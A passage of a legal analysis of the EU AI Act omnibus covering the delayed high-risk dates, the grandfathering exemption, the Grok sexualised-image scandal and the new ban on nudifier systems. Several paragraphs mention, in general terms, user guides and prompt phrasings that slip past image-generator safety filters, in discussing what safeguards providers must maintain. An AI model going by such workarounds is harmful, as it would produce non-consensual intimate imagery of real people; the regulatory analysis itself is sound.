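With fixed dates, companies know when they must comply, but nothing in Article 113 makes the start depend on standards, guidelines or working national authorities being in place. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, providers will have to comply without them to explain how, which the delay was supposed to prevent.

Under the Commission's trigger, too, the rules could have taken effect before the standards were ready, because its backstop dates would have applied regardless. Only the telecoms groups' proposal, which would have started the rules a year after the standards were ready, would have prevented this, but it set no end date for the delay. It would also have given companies that send experts to the standards committees a reason to slow the work, since they would have gained more time to comply.

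Dropping the trigger probably made little difference to the timing. If CEN and CENELEC had met their target and finished all the standards by the end of 2026, and citation had then taken three months, as it did for EN 18286, the Commission could have adopted its decision at the end of March 2027. The hiring tool's duties would have started about two months before the fixed date, and the insulin pump's about four months before. An earlier start would have been possible only if the Commission had accepted less than the full set of standards. Companies would have spent more than a year not knowing their deadline for a small or uncertain gain, so Parliament and the Council seem to have had the better argument on this point.

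A more serious worry is that the EU could move the fixed dates again. The original Act also set fixed dates, and the EU replaced the first of them six days before it arrived. Recital 40 of the amending regulation justifies this by citing delays in preparing standards and appointing national authorities. If both are still late in 2027, the EU could use the same reasoning, and this precedent, to justify a second delay. A company that spent heavily to be ready for August 2026 may well wonder whether to do so again.

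The legislators evidently saw the risk. The same recital says that the Commission should have its support measures in place "in due time" to avoid further delays. But recitals do not create duties of their own, and "in due time" is not a specific deadline. The regulation does set deadlines for some of the guidance. The Commission must publish guidelines on combining the Act with product safety laws by 1 August 2027, a year before the Annex I duties start. Guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, which leaves Annex III providers three months to use it. The regulation sets no equivalent deadline for the harmonised standards, which the Commission does not write. If the standards do not appear, the Commission could adopt common specifications instead, which also bring a presumption of conformity.

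Since July, people who want quite different things have complained about the law. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that a later start date only gives the EU more time without changing those demands. Civil society groups, by contrast, urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement of the Act, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI.

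The first omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, which was fast. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose any second delay by late March 2027 for it to take effect before the Annex III duties begin.

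## Systems sold before the start date

A system already on sale when the AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply may never have to meet them. Under Article 111(2), the rules cover such a system only if its design changes significantly after that date. Lawyers call this kind of exemption a grandfathering clause. Delaying the start dates extends the exemption to products that go on sale during the delay.

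The original Act already contained the exemption, with a cut-off of 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. The omnibus changes the cut-off to the day the high-risk rules start. For Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, it moves by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. For Annex I systems it moves by two years, to 2 August 2028, although the duties themselves moved by only one, because the original cut-off fell a year before those duties began. An insulin pump launched in spring 2027 would have had to meet the Act's requirements from that August, but its maker can now keep selling the same pump without ever meeting them.

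### One early sale covers the later ones

A system meets the cut-off if it was placed on the market or put into service before that date. Article 3 of the Act defines placing on the market as making a system available in the EU for the first time, by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service means supplying a system to a deployer for its first use, or starting to use one's own system, for its intended purpose. A hiring tool that a company builds for its own recruiters can therefore qualify without being sold, but a prototype that nobody outside the development team has used does not.

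EU product law normally applies the first test to each unit. If a toy maker keeps producing the same doll, each new doll must meet the rules in force when the maker first supplies it. If Article 111(2) worked this way, the provider of a hiring tool could leave existing customers' systems unchanged but would have to comply before supplying new customers.

Recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation applies the exemption to a "type and model" of system. Once a provider has lawfully supplied one unit before the cut-off, it may keep supplying others with no new duties or certificate, as long as it does not change the design.

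The legislators presented this as a clarification, but it may matter as much as the new dates because the exemption has no general end date. One sale in November 2027 is enough to exempt sales of the same model to a thousand customers in 2031. The exemption is also hard to apply to software, because a unit could be a licence, an installed copy or a subscriber's account, and the recital does not settle when two versions count as the same model. Recitals are not binding, so the Court of Justice could still interpret the exemption more narrowly.

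### When a change is significant

Article 111(2) does not define a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act treats it as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines. A change qualifies if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or if it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the result is legally a new system that needs a new assessment.

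This definition is hard to apply to an exempt system, which may never have had a conformity assessment. Without one, the provider cannot have planned for any changes in it, so on a strict reading any change that affects accuracy or bias, for example, would end the exemption. But the provider could argue that no change can affect the compliance of a system that never had to comply. The strict reading seems closer to the law's purpose, though the text does not settle the matter.

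*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a paper on AI in credit scoring, treats Article 43(4) as the key provision for systems that keep learning. Under that article, changes do not count as substantial if the provider set them in advance and described them at the first conformity assessment. The provider of a compliant tool can therefore retrain it every quarter under a documented plan. An exempt tool that was never assessed has no such plan, so its provider may have less freedom to change it.

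Researchers have tried to sort updates by whether they count as substantial modifications. *Update Opacity* (2026) always counts a new purpose as one. Material changes to the data can require a new assessment if they affect compliance, and so can unplanned changes to transparency or human oversight. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to classify updates by technique. They would treat new system prompts (standing instructions to a language model) and light fine-tuning as minor, and heavy fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from feedback as substantial. The paper objects that such proposals never first establish what counts as the model. The objection has some force for a CV tool that combines a language model, a prompt and a scoring formula, since rewording one line of the prompt could reorder every shortlist.

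The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the obligations of providers and deployers to later guidelines, so they do not help with systems sold before the start date.

In practice, the provider is the first to judge its own update. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers questions for providers about how they define a relevant change, what they record about each one, and whether it amounts to a substantial modification. But the questions follow the technical documentation that the Act requires, which the provider of an exempt tool does not have to keep.

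### Two identical hiring tools

Suppose two companies independently build CV-ranking tools that work the same way. One first supplies its tool to an employer on 15 November 2027, and the other does so on 17 January 2028.

The second company must complete every step from risk management to registration before that January date, while the first company is exempt. The first company's customers are exempt too, because Article 111(2) exempts "operators", a term that includes deployers. In 2029, the Act could therefore give an applicant the right to know that one employer uses such a tool, but not that another does.

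The first company then starts updating its tool. These are the likely effects, on what seems the most natural reading of "significant change":

| Date | Update to the November tool | Likely effect on the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| February 2028 | Security patch and new screen layout | Continues |
| June 2028 | Reworded prompt for the language model | Probably continues, unless the rankings shift noticeably |
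| October 2028 | Retraining on a year of new hiring decisions | Open to dispute, but probably ends if accuracy or bias changes |
| March 2029 | New function that scores current staff for promotion | Ends, because the tool has a new purpose |

Once a change is significant, the provider has to comply in full, including with the conformity assessment. Under Article 25(1)(b), which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* discusses, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, including a customer, takes on a provider's obligations. An employer could take on these obligations by retraining the tool heavily on its own staff records.

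The October update shows how the exemption can create an unfortunate incentive to leave bias in place. If the provider discovers that its tool marks down women, it could lose the exemption by retraining the tool to fix this, but would keep it by leaving the tool unchanged. Discrimination law would still give its customers a reason to demand the fix.

### The 2030 deadline for public authorities

Systems intended for use by public authorities keep the exemption only until 2 August 2030. By then, their providers and deployers must comply whether or not the design has changed. The omnibus did not move this date, so the later start leaves Annex III systems two years and eight months between the start of the duties and the deadline, down from four years.

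The deadline covers many of the uses where AI has the most power over people, such as policing, border control and decisions on public benefits. Private employers, banks and insurers have no equivalent deadline. For example, an old exam-scoring tool made for a state examination board must comply by August 2030, but the same tool made for private training companies can stay exempt.

The boundary is less clear for products sold to both public authorities and private companies. If a provider designs a hiring tool for companies and a city council buys it, someone will have to decide whether the provider "intended" it for public authorities. A provider that wants public customers will probably make the whole product comply by 2030, which would also benefit its private customers.

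### Warnings about the gap

*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), published a week after the March vote, reported warnings from three critics. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, called the provision "a loophole" and thought the delay gave companies a reason to launch high-risk systems early, since those systems carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that a hiring system, for example, launched before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless its provider substantially alters it. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying power, also expected some companies to rush risky systems onto the market.

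Article 111(1) sets a deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI in the EU's own large databases for borders, visas and asylum, but Soares gives that date as the deadline for public authorities.

None of the three estimated how many systems would escape the rules. Vranken came closest, saying that "a large part" of the high-risk systems launched before December 2027 would. A count would be difficult because providers do not have to register high-risk systems until the duties start, and exempt systems can stay out of the EU database even then. The race to market is still a prediction. Companies have an incentive to launch early, but nobody quoted in the article named one that was doing so.

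Parliament did not try to narrow the gap. The two rapporteurs' compromise package of 11 March, published as Table.Briefings' *Co-Rapporteurs Package proposal* (2026), includes the instruction "Keep grandfathering clause". The committee report of 19 March (European Parliament, 2026) contains no amendment to Article 111(2). Its only change to Article 111 shortens the grace period for marking AI-generated content. Lagodinsky's own group tabled no amendments in plenary, and most of its members voted for the text.

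The Council also left the exemption unchanged, though it and Parliament rewrote much of the bill. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a side-by-side table of the negotiating texts from May, shows the same wording for the "type and model" recital in the Commission's bill, Parliament's and the Council's positions, and the draft agreement.

### How much the exemption matters

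Article 111(2) expressly keeps the Act's bans in force for exempt systems, so a system that infers employees' emotions at work is illegal however old it is. But the bans cover only a short list of practices, which does not include ranking CVs.

The General Data Protection Regulation reaches further. It requires employers to tell applicants how they use their data, and it restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. But most of its duties fall on the employer rather than the company that built the tool, and the limits on automated decisions are harder to invoke if a recruiter looks at the ranking before rejecting someone.

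Equality law forbids discrimination whatever tool an employer uses, but discrimination is hard to prove because a rejected applicant sees neither the tool's scores nor the data behind them. The amended Article 77 lets equality bodies obtain, through the market surveillance authority, documents that companies keep under the AI Act. An exempt tool may have no such documents. Equality bodies can still investigate it using any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly, but with less information.

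Consumer law helps someone refused a loan more than someone refused a job, because a job applicant is not buying anything. The exemption leaves a smaller gap in protection for Annex I products, since an exempt insulin pump must still pass an outside assessment under medical device law.

Applying new duties to old products can also be difficult. A provider may be unable to document how it collected training data years ago, and withdrawing a working system would disrupt its customers. These are good reasons for extra time, but weaker reasons for the clause's open-ended exemption. The same article gives existing systems for public authorities until 2030 to comply, and existing generative systems a few months to start marking their output. The legislators could also have set a date for private hiring and credit tools.

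The gap will probably shrink because AI products rarely stay the same for long. A hiring tool that runs on another company's language model will have to switch when the developer withdraws that model, and the switch would be hard to present as a minor change. Customers will also expect improvements. Caroli's "indefinitely" is legally correct, but it probably overstates how long most commercial tools will stay exempt. The exemption will last longest for tools that their providers have stopped developing, which will keep ranking applicants with whatever biases they learned at the start.

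## The Grok image scandal

The nudifier ban entered the omnibus because of a scandal that broke six weeks after the Commission published its bill. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and at the time also owned the social network X. Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter photos that other people had posted, and the account then posted the results publicly.

### What Grok produced

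In August 2025 xAI gave Grok's website a "Spicy Mode" for adult content. Over the following months users of X increasingly asked the Grok account to undress people, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research group AI Forensics. On 28 December the account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls aged about 12 to 16.

Three days later Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and demand rose sharply. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Many showed real women in bikinis or sexual poses, and some showed children. The victims included actresses, musicians and ordinary X users. Grok's website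 and app produced more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts.

Specialist nudifier sites had existed for years. Grok brought the same capability to a major social network, and users did not have to defeat any safeguards to get nudified images. xAI does not seem to have put much effort into preventing them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, though the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. On 3 January, Musk put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

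### How well the restrictions held

On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited image creation on the Grok account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, X said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing.

On X itself, this worked fairly well. AI Forensics found that images of people in minimal attire fell from around half of the account's output in late December to under 10% by 13–14 January. The account then stopped meeting most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, according to Conger and colleagues. Older images were slower to disappear, and on 15 January X still hosted 29% of the sexualised images of children that one research group had found in its sample, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

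The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. In June 2026, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on the website. Guides to getting around the restrictions circulated openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

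### Measuring the scale

Several groups measured what the account was publishing. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images for AI Forensics without filtering for content and classified them with a Google vision model. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, also used AI to classify a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports its counts. Conger and colleagues used one model to find women in 525,000 images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed 24 hours of output, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), and TechSpot reports the share she calculated.

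| Analysis | Images and period | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| CCDH | 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | People in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
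| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |

Scaled up to all the account's posts, the Times figure is 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, and CCDH's is about three million of men, women and children in eleven days. Oh's count of about 6,700 an hour, or some 160,000 a day, is in the same range. The shares probably differ mostly because the counts used different definitions and covered different dates.

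Bouchaud found that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that includes 18-year-olds and people in ordinary clothes. A manual check of this group found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children, or 0.5% of its sample, and extrapolated to a total of about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the researchers judged every age correctly. Vergnolle writes of "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, which goes further than the data because CCDH's definition also includes children in swimwear.

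None of these studies measured consent. CCDH did not look at what users had asked for, so its three million images could include pictures of people who wanted them, such as Musk's own bikini picture, and of people who do not exist. Bouchaud found some indirect evidence that most people in the images had not agreed. In 97.5% of replies tagging Grok, the tag came from someone other than the original poster, though this figure covers every kind of request, not only those for images.

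The counts also leave out material made privately in the app and on the website, and they do not show how many victims there were, how many lived in the EU, or how much of this material a nudifier ban would address. A woman in an ordinary bikini can count as sexualised in these figures, whereas for adults, the final ban covers only intimate body parts and sexual activity.

### The investigations

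The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had issued its first fine under that law to X in December 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Tackling AI deepfakes and sexual exploitation on social media* (2026). On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

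The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), they concern whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before doing so. The Commission also widened an older case to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. Ireland's media regulator is taking part, IT-Online reports. The maximum fine is 6% of the company's worldwide turnover.

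X's risk reports look weak. None of the three annual reports mentions or assesses Grok, Vergnolle found, and one rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". But the investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. On 2 December, the Commission sent Apple, Google and Meta formal questions about how they keep nudifier apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). In January, Apple and Google kept Grok in their app stores although their own policies forbid such apps.

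National authorities opened cases of their own:

- French authorities began an investigation on 2 January and searched X's Paris office on 3 February. By March, prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites.
- Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok images by March, according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission had opened an inquiry into X the month before.
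- A Dutch court ruled in the week of Parliament's vote that Grok must be disabled in the Netherlands, Dutch News' *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps* (2026) reports.

Some governments outside the EU moved faster. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 12 January, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X the same day. California's attorney general began one into xAI two days later. The UK also brought forward a law that makes creating such deepfakes a crime, according to the IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*. Ofcom was still criticising X's moderation in October, but over illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). SpaceX, which has since taken over xAI, estimated its legal risks from Grok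 at more than €460 million in the filing for its stock market listing, according to Clubic.

### The laws that already applied

Existing EU law applied to these images. Besides its rules on risk, the DSA requires platforms to remove illegal content promptly once someone reports it. But the law is designed for platforms that only host what users create, whereas Grok generates images itself. When AI Forensics wrote its brief in January, the DSA did not cover Grok's own website and app, so pressure on X could push users there.

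A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to make it a crime, by June 2027, to produce or manipulate material so that someone appears to engage in sexual activity and then share it without that person's consent. The offence doesn't cover images that are made but never shared, and it targets the person who shares the image more than the company that supplied the tool.

Data protection law applies because a recognisable picture of someone is personal data, and a company needs a legal basis to process it, but the victim usually has to find the image and complain. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) criticise both data protection law and the DSA for this, and add that the strongest platform duties do not cover the small, often offshore sites where most of the harm occurs. They searched 200 such sites for the names of all 720 MEPs and found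 50, of whom 46 were women. For most of the 50, the sites held only a link to a nudifier, a request or a leftover search result, but eight women appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online.

The AI Act's marking obligation did not start until August 2026, and it would have done little for the victims, because a machine-readable label can help a platform detect a fake nude but the person in it is still humiliated. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which committed it to identifying risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. AI Forensics thought this commitment gave the AI Office grounds to investigate.

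None of these laws prohibited putting a nudifier on the market, so a company could offer one in the EU even if almost everything its customers did with it was illegal. More than 50 MEPs had asked the Commission whether the AI Act already banned such tools, and in March it replied that it had "concluded that they would not" be covered. This included systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

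Vergnolle doubts that a new prohibition was the best answer, since the EU had not vigorously enforced the rules it already had. This objection is strong for X, because the Commission had the power to act against the platform and X's risk reports had left out Grok for years. It is weaker for small nudifier sites, which do not have to file such reports. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh argues that even on X the problem was not limited to Grok.

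### From scandal to amendment

Parliament had raised concerns about nudifier apps before the scandal. In October 2025 a committee report by Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, called on the EU to address the ethical and legal problems of AI nudity apps, according to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. On 26 November, a week after the Commission had published the omnibus, the full Parliament asked for "urgent action" on the apps. These were general calls in a text about protecting children online, and the Grok scandal turned them into a demand for a ban.

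On 8 January Renew MEPs wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. *Grok’s AI porn must stop* (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026) quotes their Slovak colleague Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová as saying that nudifiers "should be banned in Europe. Full stop". A week later 57 MEPs from the EPP, the S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left called for a ban under the AI Act, according to CADE's *EU lawmakers urge ban on AI nudification apps after Grok controversy*. The Commission is supposed to review the list of banned practices every year, but it missed the first deadline in August 2025, as MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) points out.

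McNamara, who would soon become one of the two rapporteurs, was sympathetic. He told Politico that the legislators had meant to ban this kind of harm but had not foreseen how fast such images would spread, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal*. Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reports that the draft he and Kokalari wrote in February contained no ban. The committees added one in their March compromise.

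By then the governments had their own version. Spain proposed a ban in January, and by 11 February both Spain and France had submitted wording, according to Stieffatre's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act*. The French text also named child sexual abuse material. In written comments to the Council of the European Union, Ireland wanted careful wording to avoid unintended consequences, Slovenia warned against duplicating existing laws, and Belgium was waiting for the Council's lawyers. Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, still put the ban in its final draft, with support from Germany and Slovakia, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI*. The Council adopted its position five days before Parliament's committees voted.

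La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026) presents the ban as the Spanish government's own achievement. Spain and France deserve much of the credit for getting it through the Council, but MEPs from five groups had publicly asked for a ban by mid-January. Parliament and the Council agreed on a common version on 7 May.

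## How the ban on nudifier systems works

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned nudifiers. Its new point (ba) covers intimate material of real people made without their consent, and its new point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. Paragraphs 1a and 1b limit when providers and deployers are in breach of the ban and exempt some minor edits. Only some of these provisions come from the text Parliament adopted in March.

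### From Parliament's wording to the final law

Parliament voted to ban any AI system that alters or generates lifelike pictures or footage "so as to depict sexually explicit activities or the intimate parts" of an identifiable person who has not consented. Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus Update* (2026), which quotes this wording, describes an exception for developers and users who have put effective safety measures in place. In Parliament's summary, the exception is for systems whose safeguards prevent users from creating such images.

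Parliament therefore defined the ban by what a system does and exempted systems with effective safeguards. This works well enough for an undressing app, but a literal reading gives strange results in other cases. An advertising agency that made pictures of cars with a poorly filtered image generator would have been using a banned system. An employee who tricked a well-filtered generator into producing a fake nude of a colleague could have argued that the exemption applied. A court might have avoided both results, but the final law does so directly by making the user's purpose decisive.

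The table compares Parliament's text with the European Union's final regulation.

| | Parliament, 26 March | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Images and videos | Images, videos, audio and similar material |
| Consent | Consent, with no further detail | Freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent to that generation or manipulation |
| Child sexual abuse material | No separate ban | Separate ban in point (bb) |
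| Providers | Exempt if they have effective safety measures | Liable if the system is meant for this, or if it foreseeably does it and lacks adequate safeguards |
| Users | Same exception as for developers | Deployers are liable only if they use the system for this purpose |

Adding audio means that a fake recording of someone having sex, made with a cloned voice, can now count without any picture. The longer definition of consent requires a person to agree to the AI material itself. Someone who makes an AI video from a naked photo therefore cannot argue in defence that the woman let a partner take the photo.

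The Council's position had already extended the ban to systems that can generate child sexual abuse material, as child protection groups had urged. Child Helpline International reports in *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* that it joined the hotline network INHOPE, the Internet Watch Foundation and others in calling for a global ban on nudifying apps, and that it saw the omnibus as a chance to add new prohibitions to Article 5.

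Point (bb) does not require an identifiable victim, because a ban limited to identifiable people would have missed much of the AI-generated child sexual abuse material. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) points out that generative tools can make sexual images of children without starting from a photograph of a real child. Consent makes no difference under point (bb), which takes its definition of the material from a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse.

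The one exception is for people who have a defence under national law. Recital 13 of the regulation gives as examples police investigating a crime and testers checking whether a system complies with the ban. Testers need this protection because the surest way to find out whether a filter blocks such images is to try to produce them. But the defence depends on national law, so a developer may have it in only some member states.

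### What the material has to show

Point (ba) applies only to realistic material. Under recital 12, the person's face, voice or body must appear in a credible, real-life manner, but the setting can be absurd, so a realistic nude image of a real person on Mars would count. The body does not have to match the person's real one. Otherwise, a provider might argue that the picture shows somebody else's body, because a nudifier can only approximate what is under someone's clothes.

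The person must be identifiable, a term the recital doesn't explain. Data protection law uses the same term to include people who can be identified indirectly as well as by name. If courts take that approach, a person whose face isn't shown could still be identifiable from a distinctive tattoo or the account name next to the picture.

It must also show either sexually explicit activity or intimate parts. The recital lists the genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The ban does not cover partial nudity that shows none of these.

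Many of the Grok account's pictures fall outside the ban, because a system that puts a real woman in an ordinary bikini against her will does not breach point (ba). Thongs are a harder case, since the list of intimate parts includes exposed buttocks. Parliament's version would probably have had the same limit, because it too referred to intimate parts. The ban fits the more explicit material from Grok's website and app much better.

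Finally, the person in the picture must not have consented. Permission from whoever uploads the photo is worthless unless that is the same person.

### How a provider breaks the ban

The ban allows anyone to develop a model that can produce nudes. A provider breaks it only by placing a system on the market or putting it into service in one of two situations.

The simpler case is a system whose purpose is to make the forbidden material. An app advertised for undressing classmates is still banned if the company adds a filter that blocks images of celebrities. A service for adult performers who want synthetic versions of themselves could be lawful, but under recital 12 it should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted.

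The ban can also apply to systems with a different purpose, such as general image generators. The forbidden output must be a reasonably foreseeable result of the system's design, training, capabilities or user features. It must also be reproducible, so a single chance image is not enough, and users must be able to get it without significant technical modification. Even then, the ban does not apply if the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the output and correct any misuse that it observes or others report.

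The recital lists examples of such safeguards. A developer can remove sexual images from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, check incoming prompts, and scan images before showing them. It can also restrict use of the system, detect abusive accounts, and respond to reports from victims. No provider has to do everything on the list. The safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, which would include prompts that users share for that purpose.

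Because providers must correct misuse, their obligation continues after launch. A provider could launch with the best filter available and still break the law later if a workaround spread and the provider did nothing. Companies that run a system on their own servers can monitor and block abuse, so the recital sets a higher standard for them than for developers whose software is already on other people's computers.

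### The narrower rule for deployers

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, regardless of how good the system's safeguards are. For example, an agency employee who tricks a well-filtered generator into making a fake nude image of a colleague now clearly falls within the ban if they do it in a professional capacity, while an agency that uses a badly filtered generator to make pictures of cars does not.

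The ban also excludes accidents. If a fashion retailer asks an image generator to show its fashion model in a summer dress and gets a topless picture instead, the retailer has not violated Article 5, although repeated accidents would be evidence against the generator's provider. A retailer that kept repeating the request because it wanted the topless picture could not rely on this exclusion.

### A dedicated undressing app

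An app that takes a photo of a clothed woman and returns a nude is, in principle, the easiest case. Its name, advertising and menu make its purpose plain. The provider will probably reply that it intends the app only for photos of people who have consented, and point to a box that users tick to confirm this.

The main precaution on the biggest nudifier sites appears to be a box that uploaders tick to say the person depicted has consented. It is hard to see how this reliably collects that person's own consent, which has to be explicit and specific. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, written with Benjamin Shultz for the publication Indicator, found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Many also let users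 turn a photo into an explicit video and choose from a menu of sex acts.

The two journalists tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a nonexistent woman or man, to avoid undressing a real person. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

This is strong evidence that the sites do little to check what users upload. It does not quite prove a breach, because the test pictures showed no identifiable person whose consent was needed. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process photos, or a legally protected way to test the sites with real pictures donated by volunteers. The second idea seems more practical for offshore sites. If a site made a nude image of a volunteer without proof of consent, it would have difficulty defending its reliance on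 a checkbox.

The ban is harder to apply to some businesses connected to the apps. Shultz and colleagues found 22 members of the European Parliament on "gateway" pages, which put a link to an AI generation tool next to a politician's biography or portrait. The operator of such a page may neither provide the system nor use it. The researchers want EU rules to cover these sites as well.

### A general image model with filters

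Suppose an image generator lets users upload photos and describe the changes they want. It blocks requests to undress people, but one user finds a phrasing that gets past the filter.

If the phrasing gets past the provider's filter only once in several hundred attempts, the output is arguably not reproducible. If it works most of the time and appears on a popular forum, anyone can reproduce the output without technical skill. The provider then has to rely on its safeguards, and would need to show that its filter met the standard of the time and that it closed the gap once it knew about it.

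How fast it must do so is unclear, because the ban sets no time limit. The omnibus also sets no time limit for taking down the images themselves. Shultz and colleagues criticise this gap and note that new American and British rules require removal within 48 hours.

A system with as few safeguards as Grok's app had in early January would probably have been banned under this test, even without proof that xAI wanted it to produce explicit images.

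### An open-weight model that others have altered

Open-weight models raise harder questions because the developer publishes the model's parameters, which anyone can download and change. If someone retrains such a model on thousands of nude photographs and builds an undressing site with it, that person is the provider of a system with a forbidden purpose. The original developer is probably not liable, since retraining is a significant technical modification.

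The developer's position is weaker if its only protection is a separate filter that a user can switch off by deleting a line of code, since that change is hardly significant. The developer may therefore have to build protection into the model itself, for example by removing nude pictures from the training data. It could argue that the ban covers AI systems, and that weights without an interface are only a model. It could not rely on the AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems, which does not extend to the practices banned in Article 5.

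At least two of the sites in the Indicator test sent users' photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba's own responsibility might depend on whether the sites had altered the model, which the label does not show.

### Clothes, cartoons, medicine and old photographs

Recital 12 and paragraph 1b settle several more ordinary uses:

| Use | Result under point (ba) |
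|---|---|
| A try-on service shows a customer in a new coat | Allowed, because no intimate parts are visible |
| The same service shows her in lingerie that exposes her breasts | Allowed with her explicit consent |
| A drawing program makes a cartoon of a naked politician | Allowed, because the depiction is not realistic |
| A surgeon simulates a breast reconstruction for a patient | Allowed with the patient's explicit consent |
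| A doctor needs such an image to treat an unconscious patient in an emergency | Allowed, within medical and data protection law |
| Software changes the background of an existing nude photo | Allowed, because it exposes nothing more |
| Software turns an existing topless photo into a full nude | Banned without the person's consent |

The ban does not cover depictions of cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. However, a credible face can make a depiction realistic, and the recital does not address a photographic face on a cartoon body. Whether the ban covers a cartoon of a child depends on the definitions in the 2011 directive, because point (bb) has no realism test of its own.

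An ex-partner who uses AI to brighten an old intimate photo and change its background does not break the ban, even if the woman in it objects. The legislators evidently wanted to keep ordinary photo editing out of Article 5. Sharpening a blurred part of her body would be riskier, because it could expose more of her. Sharing the picture can still break other laws.

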